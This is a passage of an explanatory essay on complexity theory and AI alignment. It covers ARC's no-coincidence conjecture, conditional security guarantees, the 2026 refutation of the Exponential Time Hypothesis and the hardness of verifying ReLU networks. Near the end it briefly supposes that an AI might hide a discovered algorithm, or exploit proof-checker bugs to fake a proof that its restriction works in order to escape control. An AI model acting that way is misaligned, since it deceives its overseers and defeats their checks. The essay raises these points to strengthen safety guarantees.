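Some circuits have no hits, such as the one that flips every bit, which turns the zeros at the end into ones. Random draws produce such circuits far more often than the formula suggests. ARC describes a way to draw circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate takes three wires and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so the probability of drawing any given one is above 10^(−70,000). The formula gives a probability of about 10^(−455,000) that a circuit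 has no hits. If luck were the only way to have no hits, we wouldn't expect any circuit of this size to have none. ARC infers that any circuit without hits must have some structure that explains why.

The conjecture is that a short string can always point out this structure. It states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and a certificate π (ARC's "advice string"), such that

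- whenever P(C) is true, V accepts C with at least one π of length polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, V rejects every π.

V only has to recognise structure that could explain why C has no hits, not prove that it has none. Suppose C leaves the first n bits unchanged and transforms the other 2n with no discernible structure. Whether an input is a hit then depends only on its middle n bits. That makes 2^n cases, each with about a 2^(−n) chance of being a hit, so C has no hits with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the 37% of these circuits that have no hits, and if it can't distinguish them from the rest, it must accept them all. The conjecture permits this because very few random circuits leave n bits unchanged.

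### Two versions that failed

ARC had tried two simpler versions before this one. In the earliest, C has n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence is that C always outputs 1. If random circuits behaved like random functions, a trivial verifier would make this version true without any explanation of the coincidence. V could ignore π, run C on seven fixed inputs, and accept if every output is 1. Only 1 random circuit in 128 would pass, which is less than 1%.

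But random circuits often don't behave like random functions. ARC notes that under some of the most natural ways of sampling circuits, such as using very many layers, most circuits compute a constant. If 40% of random circuits always output 1, V has to accept those 40%, so it can't reject 99% of random circuits. The conjecture would then be false, again for a reason unrelated to explanations.

In ARC's next version, C had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that C never outputs n zeros. This defeats the trivial verifier, because a typical random function outputs n zeros on only about one input in 2^n, and at n = 100 nobody would find such an input by trying a few. Constant circuits were still a problem.

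Reversible circuits can't compute constants, because they map different inputs to different outputs. Theorists also conjecture that no fast program can tell random reversible circuits of moderate depth from random permutations. So ARC switched to reversible circuits and kept the idea behind the conjecture. It would revise the current wording too if someone found another trivial verifier.

### How the conjecture relates to NP and coNP

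Deciding whether a circuit has no hits is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a hit is a short certificate that P(C) is false. To show it is coNP-hard, ARC takes an ordinary circuit C with n inputs and one output, and defines a circuit C′ that takes three blocks of n bits, called x, y and z. C′ leaves x and y unchanged. It also leaves z unchanged if C(x) = 1, but flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. Because x is unchanged, applying C′ twice restores z, so C′ is reversible.

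Now let z be n zeros. If C(x) = 1 for some x, then C′ leaves z alone and the input is a hit. If C(x) = 0 for every x, then C′ always turns z into n ones, so it has no hits. P(C′) is therefore true exactly when C is unsatisfiable or, in the developer's terms, safe. (A footnote in ARC's post has this the wrong way round, but its conclusion that the problem is coNP-hard is correct.)

The conjecture could be true even if NP ≠ coNP, because V only has to reject 99% of random circuits. This requirement is much weaker than rejecting every circuit that has a hit. If V had to do that, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

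If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because V can check certificates for P(C) and reject every circuit that has a hit. This works as long as fewer than 1% of random circuits have no hits. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, cite a proof by Gay and colleagues that a random reversible circuit's outputs are nearly independent. Even pairwise independence would be enough, because the number of hits would then have a mean of about 2^n and a variance no larger than that. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of no hits would be at most about 2^(−n), which is below 1% once n is at least 7. Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks that if circuits without hits had turned out to be common, ARC would have had to abandon the conjecture, because P(C) would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

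It follows that disproving the conjecture outright would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. A conditional refutation would be a more realistic goal. For instance, someone might show that the conjecture fails if a certain kind of cryptography is secure, which wouldn't require proving P ≠ NP. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof, a disproof or a conditional refutation.

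### Why a proof may be impossible

ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to rule out circuits of every large size that have no hits purely by chance. The estimated probability of this is tiny, e^(−2^n), but the estimate treats circuits as random permutations, and particular circuits aren't random.

ARC nevertheless considers it realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works. In its later post, ARC guesses that the best way to communicate structure is some form of compression. With a simple verifier based on compression, for example, someone could prove one half of the conjecture but would have to assume the other half.

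Suppose V runs π as a program for a polynomial number of steps and accepts if π prints C. π must be at least eight bits shorter than the string needed to pick out one circuit among all those of C's size. There are too few such programs to print even 1% of these circuits, so V rejects more than 99% of them.

V also has to accept every circuit without hits, so each of them must have a short, fast program that prints it. For large n, a short but slow program always exists. At most about one circuit in 2^n has no hits, so a program can list all such circuits and print the one at a given position. The position takes about n fewer bits to write down than an arbitrary circuit, but making the list takes exponential time. V fails on any circuit without hits whose fast programs are all too long. In ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, the ones without hits had very obvious structure, but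 this may not hold for large circuits.

### Reducing the error rate

Glauber de Bona asked whether there is anything special about 99%. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, de Bona starts with a working verifier V and tries to reduce its false positives, the circuits that V accepts even though they have hits. The method has three steps:

1. Observe that "is C a false positive?" is an NP question. A certificate for yes consists of a π that V accepts and a hit.
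2. Find a reduction f that turns C into another reversible circuit f(C), which has a hit exactly when C is a false positive. Such a reduction exists because deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-complete.
3. Accept C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with its own certificate.

If C has no hits, it isn't a false positive, so f(C) has no hits either and V accepts both. If C is a false positive, f(C) has a hit, and V may reject f(C). De Bona's Reduction-Regularity assumption is that, for a suitable f, V does so at least a fixed share δ of the time. Repeating the method m times then multiplies the false positive rate by at most (1 − δ)^m.

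With δ = 0.1, getting from 1% to one in a million takes up to 88 rounds. If each reduction squares the size of the circuit, de Bona's bound on the running time after 88 rounds is still polynomial in the original size, but its degree is at least 2^88, which is too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

Hilton replied that the amplified conjecture seems plausible, and that even a proof without the extra assumption wouldn't much reduce confidence in the principle. A faster method would have mattered more. At n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, so a false positive rate below 10^(−70,000) means no false positives. If the running time grew only in proportion to the number of zeros in the error rate, V could be made exact in polynomial time, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Another reply from ARC called it unlikely that anyone could easily show this.

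Reduction-Regularity may also be false. The circuits that f produces probably share a recognisable construction, as C′ does above. V has to accept every one that has no hits, and if it can't distinguish these from the others, it will accept the others too and the method gains nothing. De Bona answers that reducing through another NP-complete problem would probably remove the structure that V recognises.

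### Obfuscation

De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, and Neyman acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists agree. The main reason for doubt is obfuscation, which can hide how a program works. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson suspects that a circuit or network with this kind of unlikely property may by default have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

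Deliberate obfuscation doesn't by itself refute the conjecture. Suppose someone obfuscates the circuit that flips every bit. A certificate can contain the original circuit, an explanation of why it has no hits, and the random bits that the obfuscator used. V then reruns the obfuscator and checks that it outputs the obfuscated circuit. There may be no fast way to find this certificate, but the conjecture requires only that it exists. A counterexample would have to be inscrutable without anyone having obfuscated it, since otherwise the certificate could include the original.

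A developer needs a certificate that someone can find, so deliberate obfuscation is a more serious problem in practice. ARC plans to address this by watching the training, which is like keeping a copy of the original circuit. ARC's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describe its network, but using that description means repeating the whole training. A useful certificate might add longer programs that reproduce the network faster. In the post, an ARC researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

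A record of the training might not be enough if it has to be short. Neyman asked Aaronson whether a short digest of a training run can always replace the full record. Aaronson found a possible counterexample in number theory. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, and fix a number b. "Training" starts from a very long random number x and produces the "model" b^x mod N. Anyone who knows x can also quickly compute c^x mod N for other numbers c.

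The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest that would serve the same purpose. For N = 3 × 11 = 33, the divisor is 2 × 10 = 20, so the digest of x = 1,000,003 is 3. But for large N, nobody knows how to compute this digest, or any other short one that works, without factoring N.

Aaronson's example answers an abstract question and may be nothing like real training, but it still challenges ARC's plan. If real training resembled the example, a short enough explanation would exist, but the program that monitors the training couldn't compute it in time.

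### Random neural networks

ARC is ultimately interested in neural networks, and Aaronson cautions that reversible circuits may differ from them in relevant ways. In the neural network version, C takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers, and the coincidence is that no input makes all n outputs negative. If each output is equally likely to be positive or negative, the arithmetic is the same as before. With n = 10, there are about a million inputs, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making every output negative.

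This version makes sense only if networks with random weights behave like random functions, and Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when they do. Give such a network two different inputs, and let k be the correlation between the values that the two inputs produce at a neuron, over the random choice of weights. For very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the correlation in the next layer is

(a₀² + a₁²k + 2!·a₂²k² + 3!·a₃²k³ + …) / (a₀² + a₁² + 2!·a₂² + 3!·a₃² + …),

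where the numbers a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on describe the neuron's function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to normally distributed inputs. The coefficient a₀ is the function's average over a standard normal input. If k = 0, the next correlation is zero only if a₀ = 0.

The usual function max(0, z) has an average of about 0.40, so two inputs with uncorrelated values in one layer have a correlation of 0.32 in the next, then 0.49, then 0.60, eventually approaching 1. A deep random network with this function therefore gives nearly the same output on almost every input, which is the defect that spoiled ARC's earlier versions. Subtracting the average, 1/√(2π), from the function makes the correlation fall instead, from 0.50 to 0.43 to 0.36 and on towards zero.

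Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the neuron's function is nonlinear and averages zero. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions without adjustment. Their result relies on an approximation for networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep. The result shows which networks the conjecture is worth asking about, but not whether the conjecture is true for them.

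### What depends on the conjecture

ARC has said that its confidence in its whole research agenda is based partly on its belief in the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, ARC may stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, describes the no-coincidence principle as the cornerstone of the agenda but finds it dubious. Matolcsi's most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A naive estimate suggests that large tables like this shouldn't exist. Two random rows of length 100 agree in exactly 50 places about 8% of the time, and a table of size 100 has 4,950 pairs of rows. If the pairs were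 independent, the expected number of suitable tables among all 2^10,000 would be about 10^(−2,430). Yet such tables exist at size 100, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expect them at every multiple of 4. When Matolcsi wrote, no simple explanation was known. ARC was therefore committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or people had missed a simple reason for it, which Matolcsi calls an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

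The Hadamard conjecture bears on the informal principle but wouldn't refute the conjecture about reversible circuits. Even if that conjecture were refuted, we might learn little about AI. V has to accept every circuit without hits, so a few exceptions at infinitely many sizes could defeat it, and training might never produce anything like them. Dunbar and Aaronson think a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models, which seems too strong.

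ARC recognises that a proof could be just as uninformative, since the certificates might be impossible to find or might not describe structure in any natural sense. If the answer turns out to have nothing to do with explanations, ARC expects the conjecture to be true.

Matolcsi's larger worry is that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of its training data, and if ARC accepts that as a brute fact, it's unclear why "the model behaves nicely when asked" shouldn't count as one too. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that ARC now accepts brute facts only about the data. In a purely computational system, such as a network that plays chess against a fixed opponent, ARC aims to explain everything, including how much losing a queen reduces the network's chance of winning. This makes ARC's position more ambitious and easier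 to test, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure to explain such a system's behavior by calling it a brute fact.

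## Guarantees that rest on unproved assumptions

ARC is basing a research agenda on a conjecture that may have no proof. Cryptographers have worked in a similar way since the 1970s. Proving that a public-key cipher is secure would prove P ≠ NP, so they assume that some well-studied problem is hard and prove security from that assumption. The barriers to proving P ≠ NP don't prevent this kind of conditional guarantee, because a proof that a cipher is secure if factoring is hard doesn't have to show that factoring is hard.

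*Magic To Do* (2016), a post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, describes modern cryptography as full of if-then papers. It criticizes them for not explaining what about the world makes ciphers secure.

### A proof by reduction

Suppose a developer locks a model's dangerous behaviour behind a password. Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem leaves little hope of proving the lock secure from P ≠ NP alone, but the developer can assume more, for example that factoring large numbers is hard. The developer multiplies two large random primes to get N, destroys the primes, picks a random password p below N, and stores only y = p² mod N. The model unlocks for any x with x² ≡ y (mod N). Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that finding square roots modulo such an N is as hard as factoring it.

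Suppose a program A, given N and the square of a random number, finds a square root with probability δ. Then anyone can use A to factor N:

1. Pick a random r and give A the number r² mod N.
2. If A returns a number s with s² ≡ r², then N divides (s − r)(s + r).
3. Compute the greatest common divisor of s − r and N. Unless s is r or −r, this is a prime factor of N.

With N = 33 and r = 4, A receives 16, which has four square roots modulo 33: 4, 7, 26 and 29. If A returns 7, the greatest common divisor of 7 − 4 = 3 and 33 is 3, which is a factor of 33. The answers 4 and 29 (which is −4) don't give a factor. A receives 16 whichever of the four roots we started with, so each time it succeeds, we get a factor with probability 1/2.

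If A takes time t, this method factors N in an average time of about 2t/δ. So if factoring N takes a million years of computing, an attacker with one day of computing has at most about a 1 in 180 million chance of opening the lock.

The theorem covers only attackers who look for a password. Someone who has the weights might delete the password check instead. The assumption also has to specify whether the attacker has a large quantum computer, which could use Shor's algorithm to factor numbers in polynomial time.

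### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Other conditional theorems assume that 3-SAT is hard. Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^n steps. For 100 variables, that is about 10^21 steps instead of 10^30.

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that such improvements have a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), apart from polynomial factors. A stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, where each clause has up to k variables. It states that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

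OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published another the next day. An internal research version of Claude had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. For every fixed k, both algorithms count the satisfying settings of a k-SAT formula in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

times a polynomial. The exponent divided by n tends to zero, so this eventually beats 2^(cn) for every c > 0. It therefore refutes both ETH and SETH.

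The exponent shrinks very slowly relative to n. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the exponent would still be about 0.66n for a formula with 2^100 variables.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains why the algorithm is slow. The algorithm turns the counting problem into a sum over a network of K nodes, in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table with a number for every combination of its strings. Computing the sum means multiplying one entry from each table for every possible choice of strings, then adding the products. Brute force takes about 2^S steps, where S is the total number of bits in the strings.

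The algorithm rewrites the requirement that two nodes agree on their shared string as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each easy to compute in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and applies the same method to the smaller network. Each level of recursion squares the number of nodes needed, K, and divides the exponent by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent is proportional to 1/√log K. Halving the exponent takes two levels, so a network of 1,000 nodes has to grow to 10^12 nodes.

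Simpler proofs followed quickly. For each ε > 0, Shiva Kintali gave a separate algorithm that takes 2^(εn) steps times a polynomial. This refutes the original hypothesis, even without a single algorithm that works for all ε. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, there was also an elementary refutation by late November.

### Exhaustive search on every formula that fits in a computer

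OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on inputs below a certain size. Szeider puts this threshold at 2^131071 variables and clauses for the version in an appendix, which achieves the stated bound. The version in the main text needs more than 2^(10^10) variables. For comparison, the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, or 2^266.

Anthropic's algorithm has a lower threshold, but it is still too high for practical use. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin finds that the algorithm's proved bound beats the best earlier algorithms only above about 2^33858 clauses, and lowers this threshold to about 2^420. For general formulas, the estimated threshold falls from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9).

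Better constants can't close the rest of the gap. To beat existing algorithms on general formulas, the exponent per bit has to fall to roughly 1/10,000. If it shrinks like 1/√log₂ K, where K is the number of nodes, reaching that value takes 2^100,000,000 nodes. If it shrinks like 1/log₂ K, which Majdoddin proves is the best possible for a class containing every known construction of this kind, it still takes about 2^10,000. If it shrank like 1/√K, 10^8 nodes would be enough. A practical algorithm would therefore need a new kind of step.

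ETH failed asymptotically, which doesn't mean that 3-SAT is easier at usable sizes. For example, the refutation gives no reason to doubt the concrete assumption that no program solves every 3-SAT formula with 10,000 variables in fewer than 2^128 steps. But a theorem that begins "if ETH is true" now guarantees nothing, even about sizes at which 3-SAT got no easier. If the theorem's reduction is still sound, someone can often restate the theorem with a concrete assumption.

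An asymptotic guarantee can also be true and still provide no security in practice. Factoring may well take more than polynomial time on ordinary computers, but a desktop computer can factor a 100-digit number, so a developer who used an N of that size for the lock would have no security.

The Classic McEliece team (2025), which is behind an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes, faced a similar gap between theory and practice. Other researchers had published a method for telling the scheme's public keys from random matrices, and called it subexponential. For a code of length n, the exponent in its running time is of order n(log log n)³/(log n)², compared with n/log n for the best known decoding attacks. With natural logarithms and no hidden constants, the new exponent is larger at the lengths the scheme uses, which are below 10,000, and stays larger until n is about 10^40. The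 team also pointed out that telling keys from random matrices doesn't recover a key or decrypt a message.

Something similar happened in November 2026 with lattice problems, on which newer encryption standards are based. Anthropic published a faster quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack doesn't break the standards in use, although they expect it to improve.

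### What happened to the theorems based on ETH

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most lower bounds based on ETH need only a slightly smaller exponent. They return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithms save less than any fixed power of n, so they don't contradict SH.

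The main theorem is also proved by reduction. Let s be the number of variables plus clauses in a 3-SAT formula, and suppose a fast program turns the formula into an instance of another problem, of size N ≤ s². An algorithm that solved that problem in time 2^(N^0.49) could be used to solve 3-SAT in time about 2^(s^0.98), which would contradict SH. More generally, if N ≤ s^b, then SH rules out time 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) for every ε > 0.

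| Problem | Running time that ETH ruled out | Running time that SH rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| A round trip through n towns whose roads never cross, visiting each town once | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| The shortest tour of n points in three-dimensional space | 2^o(n^(2/3)) | 2^(n^(2/3−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | 2^o(k log k) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

SH doesn't imply ETH's lower bound for k × k Clique, the problem in the last row of the table. In this problem, people stand in k rows of k, and the task is to choose one person from each row so that all k are friends with each other. There are k^k possible choices, about 2^10,000 when k is 1,000. ETH implied that no algorithm does much better than trying them all, but SH doesn't even rule out an algorithm that takes 2^k steps, because it ignores logarithmic factors. Szeider proposes simply assuming that the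 problem is as hard as people thought.

*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) recovers many of the lost bounds from the weaker assumption that no algorithm finds k mutual friends among n people in time F(k)·n^c, where F is a computable function and c is the same for every k. ETH implies this assumption, but the refutation of ETH doesn't show that the assumption is false. The October refutation therefore didn't affect results that theorists had already proved from the weaker assumption.

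Some conclusions drawn from ETH turned out to be false, as ETH did. In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or remove at most k friendships so that people form separate groups in which everyone is friends with everyone else. Cao and Chen conjectured that this can be done in time subexponential in k, and other researchers, assuming ETH, refuted this. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows that Cao and Chen were right. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT gives a fast algorithm for Cluster Editing, though not through the usual kind of reduction.

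The refutation leaves other problems unsettled. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that finding the largest set of mutual strangers among n people now has a subexponential algorithm, but that the method fails when the people chosen must form a connected network. Expressing connectedness as a formula takes about n log n variables, which pushes the new bound above 2^n.

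### Assumptions that turned out to be true

Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the other. Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can.

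Theorists had used the conjecture to prove limits on approximation. Suppose we want to choose as few people as possible so that every friendship includes at least one of them. Repeatedly picking a friendship that isn't yet covered and choosing both friends gives at most twice the minimum number. The conjecture implied that guaranteeing 1.99 times the minimum is NP-hard. This limit now depends only on P ≠ NP. According to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, OpenAI also proved its main applications without using the conjecture.

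Many conditional theorems also assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. One of them concerns a primality test that Gary Miller published in 1976. It tests an odd number n by writing n − 1 as 2^k·d with d odd, choosing a base a, computing a^d mod n, and squaring the result k times modulo n. If n is prime and doesn't divide a, the resulting sequence ends in 1. Unless the sequence starts with 1, the number before the first 1 must be −1, because 1 and −1 are the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime.

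For n = 561, n − 1 is 16 × 35. With a = 2, the sequence starts 263, 166, 67, 1. Since 67 isn't −1 but its square is 1 modulo 561, 561 can't be prime. (It is 3 × 11 × 17, and a simpler test that looks only at the end of the sequence would have missed this.)

A composite number can pass the test with some bases. The generalized Riemann hypothesis implies that every composite n fails with at least one base up to 2(ln n)², so trying every base up to that limit takes polynomial time. For a 2,048-bit number, the limit is about four million. For decades nobody could prove without the hypothesis that this many bases was enough. People instead used Rabin's version, which picks about 40 bases at random and doesn't depend on the hypothesis. It wrongly accepts a composite number with probability below 10^(−24).

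In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved by a different method that primality testing is in P. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November 2026 to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Miller's test is now unconditionally correct, with no change to the test itself. A developer with a conditional guarantee can look for a weaker guarantee that needs no assumption, as users of the primality test did.

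### Vardi, Fortnow and the evidence for hardness

Ten years before ETH fell, two complexity theorists disagreed about relying on such assumptions. Moshe Vardi argued in a letter in Communications of the ACM, where he was then editor-in-chief, that assumptions create a "moral hazard" because researchers who are used to assuming P ≠ NP find it easier to assume more. His example was edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. Backurs and Indyk had proved that if SETH holds, no algorithm for it can be much faster than quadratic. A news story then announced that computer scientists had spent 40 years looking for a solution that doesn't exist.

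Vardi objected that the only evidence for the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was that nobody had found an algorithm fast enough to refute it. Most progress over 40 years had come from clever new algorithms, so he would bet on more of them rather than on new lower bounds.

Fortnow replied to Vardi in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that theorists have no alternative, because they can't prove strong lower bounds unconditionally. Fortnow named three strong assumptions that might be false (SETH, the Unique Games Conjecture, and the circuit lower bounds needed for full derandomization), but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon, so the assumptions were still evidence that problems such as edit distance were extremely hard. Fortnow thought Vardi was really complaining about exaggerated press coverage.

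By December 2026 the first of these assumptions had been disproved, the second had been proved, and the third was still open. A new algorithm refuted SETH, which Vardi had been right to doubt. Vardi had also asked for assumptions that match real-world difficulty more closely, and the thresholds of the new algorithms support that request. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) goes further and accuses complexity theory of having lost touch with real computation. Recht points out that Jack Edmonds, who helped introduce polynomial time as a standard in 1965, warned against making any such criterion rigid.

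Fortnow's argument still holds for its original purpose. If experts fail to break an assumption for years, the problem is probably beyond them, and they can sensibly work on something else. But a safety guarantee has to hold against AI systems, and decades of human failure are weaker evidence about what those systems can do, as the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's algorithm show.

Some assumptions have better support than others. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) publishes a two-year-old note by Gasarch on why people believed various conjectures. People have a reason to believe P ≠ NP besides the long failure to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Gasarch could find no comparable argument for the belief that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero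 takes roughly quadratic time, and only 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to that one.

### How cryptographers choose assumptions

Cryptographers prefer to base security on falsifiable assumptions. Moni Naor proposed in 2003 that if an assumption is false, someone should be able to show it by solving a published challenge whose solution others can check quickly. RSA-2048 is such a challenge for factoring. ETH has no such challenge, because only a proof could refute it, and it could still be true even if someone quickly solved any finite number of formulas. ARC's belief that surprising behaviour always has an explanation is even harder to falsify, because failing to find an explanation doesn't show that there isn't one.

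They also prefer assumptions that are simple and don't mention the system they are supposed to protect. The developer could assume that no fast program finds a working password for this particular model. The guarantee would follow in one line, but nobody outside the company would have tested the assumption. Assuming that factoring is hard is a better choice because people have studied factoring for centuries for other reasons.

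An assumption with an adjustable parameter can be fragile in a different way. Brunner and colleagues discuss a family of hypotheses by Xiaoyu Li, which state that satisfiability problems of length L can't be solved in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms refute every hypothesis with c below 1/2 and leave the others open. Assuming the hypothesis for c just above 1/2 would give the strongest theorems, but the next small improvement in algorithms might refute that hypothesis.

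Finally, cryptographers want a concrete key length, number of operations and probability of success. For the password lock, a developer could assume that no attacker using 2^100 operations can factor a random 2,048-bit N with probability above one in a million. Running an attacker 20 times with fresh values of r turns almost all of its successes into factorizations, so no attacker using 2^95 operations can open the lock with probability much above one in a million. An algorithm that outperforms others only above 2^420 clauses would not change the numbers in such a statement, but a practical improvement in factoring would.

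### What an alignment guarantee should state about its assumption

The guarantee itself should include these numbers and the kind of attacker it covers. An AI system may be a program, a trained network whose weights nobody could have predicted, or either one with access to a quantum computer, and an assumption that is plausible for one may be false for another. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) argue in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* that the social effects of computing can depend as much on obscure technical caveats as on the models behind it. For example, if a company advertises a lock as "provably safe" and mentions only in an appendix that the proof assumes factoring is hard, the advertised guarantee omits the assumption, which is the part most likely to fail.

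Developers should also report who has tried to break the assumption. If the guarantee is meant to constrain an AI system, the attempts should include some by AI systems at least as capable, and developers should repeat them as models improve. Even then, a lack of published attacks is weaker evidence for the assumption than it would be in ordinary cryptography, because an AI system that discovered a faster algorithm might not report it.

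If an AI system wrote the proof, the guarantee also depends on the proof checker being correct. Aaronson notes that past bugs in the core of Lean allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false. By 20 November 2026 no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, but mathematicians had wanted those results to be correct. A model trying to escape a restriction may have a reason to produce a false proof that the restriction works.

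The guarantee should also specify what remains if the assumption fails. Brunner and colleagues already have weaker assumptions to replace SH if it is refuted. If satisfiability problems turn out to have algorithms that run in time 2^(L^0.9), for example, theorists could still assume that some smaller power of L is needed, and the same reductions would give correspondingly weaker bounds. The developer can similarly plan ahead by using a larger N than current attacks require. If someone finds a faster way to factor, a company that runs the model on its own servers can quickly replace N, but one that has published the weights can't, so its assumption has to remain true for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

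## Results that say verifying AI systems is intractable

People also use complexity theory to argue that nobody can verify AI systems at all. These pessimistic theorems face the same obstacles as optimistic ones. Proving that no fast verifier is right about every circuit would prove P ≠ NP, so a pessimistic theorem has to assume something like P ≠ NP or cover a different situation.

| What the theorem rules out | Systems it covers | Unproved assumption |
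|---|---|---|
| A fast verifier that is right about every network | All networks of max(0, z) neurons | P ≠ NP |
| Any verifier that is right about every program | Programs with unlimited time and memory | None |
| A fast verifier that sees only outputs and is always right | Systems that can hide one bad input among exponentially many | None |
| Agreement on a list of objectives using fewer than a certain number of bits | Groups of people and AI systems, for some objectives and beliefs | None |

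Other impossibility results depend on cryptographic assumptions, which are stronger than P ≠ NP. The results in the table are all worst-case, so they don't show whether a particular network is hard to verify.

### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of ReLUs (neurons that compute max(0, z)) ever violates a linear property on a bounded set of inputs. An example of such a property is "the first output is always larger than the second". Circuits take bits, but these networks take any real numbers in a range, so the proof has to handle inputs such as 0.4.

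A benchmark by Edoardo Manino uses the same idea to test verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how it turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "x or y or not z", we can use the neuron

max(0, z − x − y).

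When the inputs are bits, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it is 1 exactly when every clause is true. To exclude inputs that aren't bits, we add two neurons for each variable and compute

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1),

which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values over all variables. The formula is then satisfiable exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v hidden neurons.

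The problem is also in NP. A certificate for a violation can list which neurons are on, meaning that z is positive. With that list fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a violating input in polynomial time if one exists.

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program verifies linear properties of every ReLU network. P ≠ NP alone doesn't imply that verification time must grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that, but OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

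### What verifiers can do now

A verifier could try every combination of on and off neurons, but there are usually far too many. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, have 300 neurons each, so each has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) combinations.

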